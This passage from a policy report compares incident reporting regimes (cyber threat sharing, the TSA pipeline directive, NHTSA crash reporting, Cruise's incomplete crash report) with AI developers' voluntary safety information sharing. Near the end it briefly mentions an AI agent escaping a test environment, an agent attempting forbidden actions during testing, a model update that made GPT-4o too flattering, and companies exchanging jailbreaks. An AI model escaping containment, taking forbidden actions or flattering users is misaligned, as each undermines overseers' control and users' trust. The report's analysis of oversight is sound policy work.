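No comparable figure existed for chemicals. In 2007 the chemical industry's trade association claimed that the Challenge was finished and had provided complete data on more than 2,200 chemicals. But Denison counted final submissions for about half of the 1,899 sponsored chemicals on the original list, and EPA had checked the quality of very few. Even the basic record of who had submitted what came from a spreadsheet that EDF maintained, because the industry had abandoned its tracking system and EPA's was hard to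 use. A government would have had to define "complete" before it could declare the programme a failure.

Outside measurement had its own weakness, because official tests took place in laboratories and car makers learned to exploit loopholes in the procedure. The official average fell to about 120 grams by 2015, well below the binding target, but car makers met the target partly by getting better at the test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that the gap between official and real-world emissions grew from less than 10% in 2001 to about 40% in 2015.

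## Cyber threat sharing and the Colonial Pipeline attack

Cyberattacks resemble AI incidents more than car emissions do, because the company involved is often the first to know about them and may be the only one. For more than two decades, the United States mainly encouraged companies in critical industries to share information about cyber threats. It broadly required them to do so only after an attack stopped a major fuel pipeline in 2021.

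### From sharing centres to a federal law

In May 1998 President Clinton signed a directive on protecting critical infrastructure, such as electricity, banking and telecommunications. It encouraged industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, and financial companies opened one of the first in 1999. A typical centre collects reports of attacks from its members and sends out warnings without naming the victim. Members don't have to contribute, and the 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cited suggests few companies did.

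Companies had legal reasons to be cautious about sharing threat information. Exchanging details of an attack with a rival might raise antitrust questions, and anything a company gave a federal agency might become public through a freedom of information request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, Congress discussed the need for legal protection with interested groups before passing the Act, which took effect on 18 December 2015.

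The Act protects the sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator is information that describes or identifies a threat, such as an internet address that attackers use or a method of exploiting a software flaw. A defensive measure is a way to detect, prevent or limit an attack.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The liability protection covers companies that monitor computer systems for threats, or that share or receive indicators and defensive measures. Under the U.S. Code, a court must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a private company over these activities if the company followed the Act's rules. For example, the company must remove personal information not directly related to the threat. Under the U.S. Congress' *H. R. 2029*, a company that shares with the federal government must also generally use a system run by the Department of Homeland Security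 (DHS).

The 2015 Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about an attack, but not over the security failures that let the attack succeed. Suppose hackers steal a million customer records from a company, which then sends the hackers' internet addresses to its competitors. Customers cannot sue the company for sending the addresses, but they can still sue it for failing to protect their records. By contrast, a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA may avoid a suspension for the mistake itself. The Act removes one reason for companies to withhold information but doesn't offer them a comparable reward for sharing it.

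The antitrust exemption allows private companies, for cybersecurity purposes, to exchange threat indicators and defensive measures and to help one another prevent, investigate or limit an attack. The Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. A proposed antitrust exemption for AI developers would need similar limits.

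The disclosure exemption prevents federal agencies from releasing indicators and defensive measures under freedom of information law. State and local disclosure laws don't apply either. Under the U.S. Code, a company also keeps its trade secret protection and any legal privilege when it gives information to the federal government. The government can use the information for cybersecurity, to respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, to protect children, and to investigate certain crimes. It cannot use the information to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, but regulators can draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules.

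The Act gives the government no power to demand information, and companies face no liability under it for not participating. It also does not let agencies make contributions a condition of a grant or contract, or withhold warnings from companies that contribute nothing. It therefore gives a government no basis to run the kind of reciprocal exchange that Kolt and colleagues proposed for AI to reduce free-riding.

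### How much companies shared

DHS launched its system, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), in 2016. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, now runs it. The free service passes indicators in real time between the computers of its participants, which include companies, government agencies and sharing centres. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG), the department's internal watchdog. Indicator totals include defensive measures.

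| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

The number of participants is a poor guide to how much they share. Participation halved in 2021, but the number of indicators fell by only 18%. In 2022 participation fell by another 10%, from 150 to 135, and the number of indicators fell by 92%.

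Most of the 2022 fall in indicators happened because one federal agency, which the inspector general did not name, stopped supplying them. It had been supplying about 9 million. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the agency had unspecified security concerns about transferring information from its own system to AIS.

The inspector general blamed the fall in participation partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation discovered the service only through its own research. But the number of participants had already fallen from 304 to 150 by 2021, so the pause in promotion cannot explain most of the decline.

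The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and passed on data from its customers. It added more than 4 million indicators to each of two collections, accounting for 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. All other contributions together came to at most about 2.3 million. If the platform left, the total could fall almost as sharply as it did in 2022.

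Even a large number of indicators may not be very useful. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of information, although participation grew in 2019 and 2020. For its 2025 report, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied, all from private organisations. The participants interviewed found AIS useful, but satisfied users may have been the most likely to respond.

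AIS is also only one of several ways to share threat information. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by several inspectors general, concluded that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. Besides AIS, federal agencies used email, written reports, websites and meetings, and in May 2024 the Treasury launched a separate feed for financial institutions. Companies that left AIS may therefore have continued to share through other channels.

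It is hard to tell from these figures whether legal protection makes companies share more. The protection stayed the same while participation rose and then fell, and the biggest loss of indicators came from a government agency, not from a company afraid of lawsuits. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, credits the Act with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecommunications networks. The Act may well have helped, but some companies would probably have cooperated against such a serious threat without it.

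### A safe harbour that keeps expiring

Congress wrote the Act to last about ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Information that companies had already shared stayed protected, but the Act no longer protected anything they shared afterwards. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned that the loss of protection might discourage companies from sharing information with each other and with the government.

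Congress has since renewed the Act three times, each time for less than a year from the date of renewal:

- On 12 November 2025 it extended the Act to 30 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, reported.
- After a second lapse of a few days, President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026. He signed it on 3 February, and it applied retroactively from the original expiry date.
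- In September 2026 Congress included another extension in a temporary funding bill, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). It runs to 11 December 2026.

The first lapse lasted six weeks and was a small test of whether companies need the protection. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the lapse appeared to have a limited effect on sharing, but gives no figures. Companies may have valued the protection less than their lawyers did. They may also have expected Congress to restore it, so their conduct during a short lapse is weak evidence of what they would do if it ended permanently.

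Congress has passed only short extensions despite support for a longer one. The White House has asked for a ten-year renewal and was still pressing Congress for a long-term one in May 2026, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026). The main obstacle to a long-term renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for homeland security and wants any renewal to address his concerns about free speech.

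The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. However, MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the bill stalled in the Senate in July, when a vote to begin debate failed. Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to overall spending, not to the cybersecurity provision. On 1 November, 35 business associations urged Congress to keep the ten-year extension in the final bill. The Act would expire on 11 December unless Congress extended it.

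This makes it harder for a company to plan, because connecting to a sharing system takes time and money, and a company that joins in November cannot know whether the protection will exist in January. Industry groups told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity, also depended on the Act's protections. CISA had not decided whether to continue AIS, which costs about $1 million a month, if the Act expired permanently.

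### The pipeline attack and the order that followed

Pipeline security rules were also voluntary until 2021. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. Its 2018 guidelines included cybersecurity recommendations, but operators did not have to follow them.

On 8 May 2021 the Colonial Pipeline Company announced that it had stopped its pipeline because of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data or systems and demand payment. The shutdown disrupted supplies of petrol and other fuels along the East Coast. TSA issued a mandatory directive on 26 May, according to the Federal Register, and it took effect on 28 May, 20 days after Colonial's announcement.

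TSA could move this quickly because it already had the legal power to bypass the usual procedures, a power EPA lacked when it wanted chemicals tested. If TSA's administrator decides that transport security requires immediate action, the agency can issue a directive without public notice, consultation or prior approval from the Secretary of Homeland Security. It can also waive the usual cost-benefit analysis.

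TSA does not appear to have stated beforehand what would make it replace its guidelines with an order. Operators therefore faced a background threat of regulation without a trigger, as the earlier sections use those terms. The Federal Register's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) describes the directive as an emergency response to the Colonial attack.

TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) applied to operators that the agency had told were critical. It had three main requirements:

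- Operators had to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA within 12 hours of identifying them.
- Within seven days, they had to name a cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy whom officials could reach at any hour.
- Within 30 days, they had to compare their practices with the 2018 guidelines, then report any gaps and a timetable for fixing them.

The third requirement gave the guidelines some legal force without making operators follow every recommendation. This fits Wildeford's account of how voluntary practices can become law, but the change happened only because of the Colonial Pipeline attack.

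The reporting duty was also meant to help other operators. CISA and TSA could use the reports, with company details removed, to identify weaknesses and issue warnings. TSA also treated the reports as sensitive security information, which limits their disclosure. So operators could warn their industry through the government without being named publicly.

### Problems with the first version

The directive defined incidents very broadly. They included any unauthorised event that "potentially" jeopardised a computer system, even if the operator was still investigating whether the event was malicious. An employee using a shared password against company policy could count as unauthorised access. An operator that followed the text closely might have had to report many trivial events, each within 12 hours.

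Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) warned that companies also had very little time to analyse a substantial amount of guidance and produce a plan for fixing gaps. Operators could send TSA comments only after the directive had been issued, and commenting did not delay their obligations.

TSA had to change the rules several times. In December 2021 it revised the definition of an incident so that companies would identify reportable events more consistently, according to a later account in the Federal Register. A second directive, issued on 19 July 2021, imposed specific security measures. A year after issuing it, TSA (2022) replaced those measures with required security outcomes and left companies to describe how they would achieve them. TSA has kept both emergency directives in force by renewing them beyond their original expiry dates.

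With the second directive, TSA therefore moved from specific rules towards broader principles, roughly the reverse of what Schuett and colleagues recommend for AI.

### The wider mandate of 2022

The pipeline directive covered only part of one industry. On 15 March 2022, ten months after the Colonial attack, President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which created reporting duties across critical industries. A covered organisation must report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

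These duties don't apply until CISA finishes a rule, because Congress left the agency to decide exactly which organisations and incidents to cover. The Act gave CISA two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to complete it. Even if CISA had met both deadlines, companies would not have had to report until about autumn 2025.

CISA published its proposal in April 2024. The proposal would cover organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, healthcare, finance and information technology, if they are too large to count as small businesses under federal standards. It would also cover some organisations of any size, such as certain hospitals and defence contractors. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

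Companies and members of Congress objected that this included too many organisations. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* explains that CISA based its definitions on older descriptions of each sector, many from 2015, that were not written to decide who must obey a law. An organisation could fall under several sectors, or meet the criteria for one it did not belong to.

They also disagreed with CISA about which incidents to report. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes a widespread concern that the proposed definition would flood the agency with minor incidents. If only one in ten covered organisations reported one incident a year, CISA would receive about 87 reports a day. The same briefing notes that companies worried about giving the government sensitive details and having to report the same event to several agencies.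 For example, the proposal would cover about 72,000 defence contractors, which already have to report cyber incidents to the Defense Department.

A narrower rule would give CISA fewer reports to process, but CISA could miss early signs of an attack spreading between companies. An incident that looks minor to one hospital may matter a great deal if 20 others have seen the same thing. Voluntary reporting of smaller incidents could fill some of this gap, as it does in aviation.

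The Act also gives CISA some means of enforcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) reports that the agency will be able to issue subpoenas and that the government can take companies to court. But CISA will usually need some reason to suspect an incident before it can demand information about it, so the detection problem that Laube and Böhme identified remains.

### Why the final rule is late

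CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and set a new target of May 2026. It planned public meetings for March and April, but Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that a lapse in DHS funding forced it to postpone them. More than 1,200 people took part in the meetings, which CISA held in June. The agency then aimed for September and missed that date too.

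On 1 October 2026, CISA sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the review was still under way on 11 November. The final text was not public, so companies did not yet know whether CISA had narrowed the definitions. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

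In the meantime, many companies can still choose whether to tell CISA about an attack, though some must report under other rules, including the pipeline directive. On 9 November the agency introduced a more detailed reporting form, which created no new duty to report.

### An emergency order and a new statute

The pipeline directive and the 2022 Act both followed the Colonial attack, but they became binding at very different speeds.

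| | Pipeline directive | 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A power TSA already had | A new statute that needs a detailed rule |
| Who must report | Operators that TSA identified as critical | About 316,000 organisations under the 2024 proposal |
| Reporting deadline | 12 hours in the first version | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for ransom payments |
| Public consultation | None before it took effect | Written comments and public meetings |
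| Time to take effect | 2 days after TSA issued it | Not in force by 11 November 2026, nearly 4 years and 8 months after signing |

The difference was partly due to the scope of each agency's task, not just its efficiency. TSA could list the operators it wanted to cover, so an overly broad definition affected a limited group. It could also issue an imperfect order and revise it later. CISA has to write definitions that work for banks, hospitals, factories and water companies at once, and a mistake could impose costs on hundreds of thousands of organisations.

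However, regulators can consult operators before a disaster. TSA could have discussed its definition of an incident with operators while the guidelines were still voluntary, then kept a directive ready. The directive might still have taken effect within weeks of the Colonial attack, and operators might have had fewer trivial events to report. Preparing a trigger's consequence in advance therefore means deciding who must report and what counts as an incident, as well as securing the legal power to act.

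Frontier AI developers are closer to the pipeline operators in this respect, because there are few enough for a government to name them. Defining an AI incident would be harder. If an AI agent tries a forbidden action during a test, that could be the first sign of a serious problem or the behavior the test was designed to provoke, and a developer might not know which within 12 hours.

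## Crash reporting for automated vehicles

In June 2021, a month after TSA issued its first pipeline directive, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used an existing power to order developers of self-driving vehicles to report crashes. NHTSA, which oversees vehicle safety, had previously asked them only for voluntary disclosure, inviting them in 2017 to publish safety assessments.

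### Voluntary safety self-assessments

NHTSA's 2017 guidance set out a 12-point self-assessment covering topics such as cybersecurity, testing and how a vehicle should behave after a crash. By early 2019, NHTSA had identified 12 companies that had published one, including Waymo, General Motors and Uber. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index listed 26 in August 2026, after the agency removed others whose links no longer worked. For comparison, NHTSA expects 67 companies a year to report crashes involving automated driving.

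According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A VSSA*, each company chose its assessment's layout, presentation and wording. Some published a general safety page on their website, and others published a printable document. The assessments were meant to show that the technology was safe and to build public confidence, so companies had little reason to dwell on failures, and they did not have to list their crashes.

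NHTSA also had an older mandatory early-warning system for defects, but it was poorly suited to automated driving. Manufacturers reported quarterly, and only when someone outside the company claimed that a defect had contributed to a death or injury. The reports did not identify vehicles with automated systems, and companies that only operated such vehicles did not have to file them.

### The Standing General Order

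NHTSA needed no new statute to require crash reports, because federal law already allowed it to require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". It used this power to issue *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) on 29 June 2021. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) reports that the agency served the order on 108 companies, including car makers, software developers and ride-hailing firms. Their duties began ten days later.

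NHTSA justified the order by citing the rapid development of the technology and the growing use of public roads to test it. It did not mention a particular crash or say that the self-assessments had missed a goal. TSA, by contrast, issued its pipeline directive in response to the Colonial attack. Neither agency appears to have said in advance what would lead it to require reports.

The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance systems, which can steer and control speed at the same time but need a human to pay attention throughout. A crash counts if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash began, so a company cannot leave one out because its system handed control back to the driver just before the impact.

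The deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of a crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified the information.

NHTSA has amended the order three times, most recently in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive changes. The second included some changes the industry had sought, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

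| Type of crash | From June 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user involved | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days, if a vehicle struck them |
| Airbag deployed | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving, no report for driver assistance |
| Other crashes with automated driving | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with exceptions for minor damage |

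A crash can be exempt from reporting if the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000, unless the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. This mostly excludes cases where another driver bumped into a stationary robotaxi. The 2025 version also no longer requires companies to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes, and it usually lets one company report on behalf of several.

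A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The order remains in force despite speculation in 2025 that the new administration would repeal it, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The current version lasts until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation, which Sidley says might require more reporting. The agency withdrew a proposed voluntary oversight programme in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

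### Objections to the burden and to publication

The industry's most successful objection was to the one-day deadline. Companies said it forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays and made errors more likely. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* largely accepts these objections. The agency often did not follow up on a report for several days, and most companies contacted it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash anyway.

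NHTSA estimates that the 2025 changes and companies' greater experience reduced annual reporting work from 31,319 hours to 19,208. It puts the labour cost at about $2.4 million a year, an average of about $22,000 for each of the 110 companies it expects to cover. A company with many vehicles on the road will pay much more than one testing a few prototypes.

NHTSA rejected other requests in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, asked for a filing deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days, but NHTSA replied that companies could file early to avoid weekends. Another commenter asked it to exempt driver assistance systems entirely. NHTSA refused because reports on those systems had informed numerous investigations.

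NHTSA lets a company claim three parts of a crash report as business secrets: the version of the system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account. It publishes the rest, apart from personal information, because similar facts are already public in police reports and crash databases. Unlike NASA's system for pilots, the order contains no promise to hold back from enforcement, since its purpose is to find defects that a company may have to fix.

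Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that tests cars, thinks the exceptions are too broad. The written account is often the best explanation of how a crash happened. The group argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be secret. NHTSA says the law prevents it from releasing genuine business secrets, even to state governments, but that it will keep reviewing companies' claims of secrecy. A state that licenses robotaxis may therefore have to ask the company for an account that the federal government already has.

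### What the reports reveal

NHTSA now expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates. It assumes that three-quarters of them will take an analyst 15 minutes each and the rest two hours each, for a total of 6,582 hours. That is roughly the work of three or four full-time employees, a small staff for screening the whole industry's serious crashes.

The reports allow NHTSA to look into a crash while the evidence is fresh and to notice when similar crashes keep happening to the same system. NHTSA says in general terms that the reports have informed investigations, but this doesn't show how many of those investigations would have started without them. The agency also learns about crashes from the news and from drivers' complaints.

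The order does not cover near misses. NHTSA declined to add them because of the extra burden, which may leave some safety problems unreported. In July 2026 the agency warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Some had blocked ambulances or driven into active emergency scenes. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anything has not crashed, so the order does not require its operator to report the incident.

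### The missing denominator

The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. Without that figure, readers cannot calculate a crash rate, and the number of crashes alone is weak evidence of how safe a system is.

Crash counts can mislead without mileage. Suppose one company reports 40 crashes in a year and another reports 10. If the first company's vehicles drove 20 million miles and the second's drove 2 million, the first had 2 crashes per million miles and the second had 5, so the first has the safer record despite reporting four times as many crashes. Counts can also mislead about trends. If reports double while mileage triples, the crash rate has fallen by a third.

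NHTSA acknowledges that the order was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It calls the order an early-warning mechanism and says that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to the burden. The agency can request mileage if it needs the data for an investigation.

This argument is stronger for driver assistance than for robotaxis. A car maker might struggle to find out how many miles its customers drove with the system switched on, whereas a robotaxi operator almost certainly knows how far its own fleet travelled. An operator can publish its own crash rate, but outsiders then have to trust its mileage figures. Even an accurate rate has to be interpreted carefully, because a mile on an empty motorway is easier to drive than a mile in central San Francisco.

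Changes to the order also make trends harder to interpret. A fall in reported minor crashes after June 2025 could reflect the new exceptions rather than fewer crashes. Under earlier versions, several companies sometimes reported the same crash, and NHTSA found that some had classified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

Reports of AI incidents would also lack a denominator. A developer whose agents carry out ten times as many tasks as a rival's could report more incidents and still have the safer system. To compare the two systems, a regulator would need to know how much each was used and how closely its developer monitored it.

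### Crashes that companies don't detect

A company that doesn't know about a crash has no duty to report it. Consumer Reports gives the example of two fatal crashes that the NTSB investigated, both involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Ford collected data from its vehicles to evaluate the system, but it had not designed that data collection to transmit crash information.

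This distorts comparisons between companies. If two car makers each have 100 reportable crashes, one whose vehicles send automatic alerts might report 95, while one that learns of crashes from lawsuits and news stories might report 40. The company with better monitoring would look more than twice as dangerous. As Laube and Böhme's model suggests, a duty to report only what a company knows can also discourage it from looking.

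Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require a company to identify and report crashes if it has the technical means to do so. The agency kept its existing definition of notice, noting that it already covers information from any source. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company has notice of a crash only if the information reaches it. This problem is probably smaller for automated driving, where vehicles carry more sensors and NHTSA expects companies to monitor all their crashes.

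### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet before coming to a final stop. She was seriously injured.

The order in force at the time required a report within a day and an update within ten days. NHTSA found that two of Cruise's reports failed to disclose what happened after the initial impact, including the dragging. The omission mattered because the dragging pointed to a fault in Cruise's own system, whereas another driver had caused the first collision.

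California's Department of Motor Vehicles said in its suspension order that Cruise had shown it video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and that the department learned of the taxi's later movement from another government agency. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown officials the full video. EVMagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors’ Cruise $1.5 Million for Crash Reporting Violations* cites reports that Cruise employees also tried to talk NHTSA out of opening an investigation and did not mention the dragging.

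The consequences came from several authorities:

- California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permission to operate driverless cars in October 2023. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and a month after the crash it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Fortune (2024).
- The California Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500 for providing incomplete information, EVMagz reports.
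- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024) adds that Cruise had to submit regular reports on its operations and meet the agency quarterly. These terms were to last two years, with an option for a third, according to Motor Authority (2024).
- In November 2024 the US Justice Department announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

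NHTSA's penalty was about 1% of the maximum for a related series of violations, which was already about $115 million in 2021. Losing permission to operate probably hurt Cruise much more, but that sanction came from a state regulator with the power to license driverless cars, and federal crash reporting had no equivalent sanction.

If Cruise had not reported the crash, the omission would have been easy to detect, because the crash happened on a city street and an injured woman went to hospital. But a partial report met the deadline, and a busy official could have accepted it unless someone compared it with the full video. For reporting to be honest, the expected penalty for withholding information must therefore outweigh the harm to the company from disclosing it, both for the report as a whole and for each damaging fact in it.

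In 2026 some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent verification of reports. The agency refused, saying this would delay urgent information and add to the burden, and that it already checks reports against police records, news stories and complaints. Delay is a good reason not to verify a report before a company files it, but a weaker reason not to check a sample afterwards against the vehicles' own recordings.

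## What AI developers have shared voluntarily

The leading American AI developers first promised the White House in July 2023 that they would share safety information. Unlike Cruise's duty to describe its crash in full, this promise was not legally binding. The developers have since set up ways to share the information, but outsiders can check very little of what they share.

### The promise of July 2023

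Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. One commitment was to share information with other companies and governments about safety concerns, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

The companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, but nobody specified what failure would trigger regulation. The White House promised "decisive action" in general terms and created no way to monitor what the companies did.

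Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

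The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Four of the indicators concerned information sharing:

| Indicator | Companies that scored |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Shares information with government | 2 of 16 |

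Every company scored on the first indicator because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Without that easy point, the average for information sharing falls from 53% to 37.5%.

Even the harder points are weak evidence that companies shared information. OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing with government because they had agreed to let the institute test their models, which is different from reporting their own findings to it. Most of the seven companies in the third row scored because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members had not yet signed their agreement to share information.

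The scores could also be too low. The companies had promised to share information but not to publicise that they had done so, and a confidential warning to an official would not have raised a company's score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future commitments require companies to publish what they did to meet each commitment, including whether they changed their conduct because of it.

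### Incident reporting by company

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, compared what developers had promised to report. It found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents, though it did find some related promises and publications.

| Company | Promise to notify government about a dangerous model | Public reports on misuse of its AI models |
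|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will notify a US agency if a model needs more than its basic level of protection | Two listed, both from 2025 |
| OpenAI | None found | Eight listed, from February 2024 to October 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | "Aims" to share information if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that it has not reduced | One listed, from January 2025 |
| Meta | None found | None found |
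| xAI | None found | None found |

A developer may have internal procedures that it doesn't publish. OpenAI told the institute that it had incident response plans for AI safety and had withdrawn a model when an update made GPT-4o too flattering, although users could see that fault for themselves.

The published misuse reports mostly describe how other people used a company's models, for example to run scams, write malicious software or spread propaganda, and how the company caught them. These reports can help rivals and the public, but publishing them is much easier than admitting that the company's own controls failed.

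### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to share information with one another. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working with members' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. It had also tried sharing material that members were publishing anyway. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

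The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, as defined at the start of this report. It focuses on risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The agreement provides for sharing this information only among members, not with governments or with developers outside the Forum, such as xAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had "successfully shared" the information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology or cybersecurity prompts that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It planned a pilot with frontier developers outside the Forum.

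The update does not include the number of warnings or any case in which one company changed a model because of what another had told it. The inspector general could show how heavily the government's cyber threat system relied on one contributor, but nobody outside the Forum could show how heavily its warnings relied on one.

Because the agreement is unpublished, outsiders also cannot check its terms:

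- whether a member must share what it finds or merely may. The Forum writes that the agreement "enables" sharing, which suggests permission and not a duty.
- whether a member that contributes nothing still receives everyone else's warnings. If it does, the agreement leaves the free-riding problem unsolved.
- how quickly a member has to pass on an urgent warning.
- what happens to a member that withholds one.

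Felstead also found very few public details about how the exchange works.

The three categories don't mention incidents or near misses. If an AI agent escaped from a test environment, its developer might share the software flaw that let it out, or treat the escape as evidence of a dangerous capability. But nothing published suggests that the developer would have to tell the other members that the escape happened.

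### Whether commercial interest explains what gets shared

According to press reports in April 2026, leading developers were sharing information about competitors' attempts to copy their models. A competitor can copy a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Developers have a commercial reason to share this information, because a company that recognises the accounts or patterns of questions involved can block them.

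The example with five developers shows why this kind of sharing is easier. In that example, a developer would lose 4 units by reporting a flaw and gain only 1.5, so it stayed silent. A developer that reports an attempt to copy its model is the victim and has little to be embarrassed about. If it loses only 1 unit by reporting and still gains 1.5, it comes out 0.5 ahead, even without a law or a safe harbour.

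Commercial interest could explain most of the sharing that outsiders know about. Warnings about model copying protect sales, and misuse reports show a company catching criminals. Exchanging jailbreaks spares each company some of the work of finding them. But safety is also a motive, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards.

Legal caution would produce much the same pattern, because sharing technical details of attacks raises fewer antitrust concerns than sharing news of a dangerous capability. Public evidence is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. A better test would be whether companies tell one another about embarrassing failures that nobody else would have noticed. The Forum has given no example of this.

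### Rivals testing each other's models

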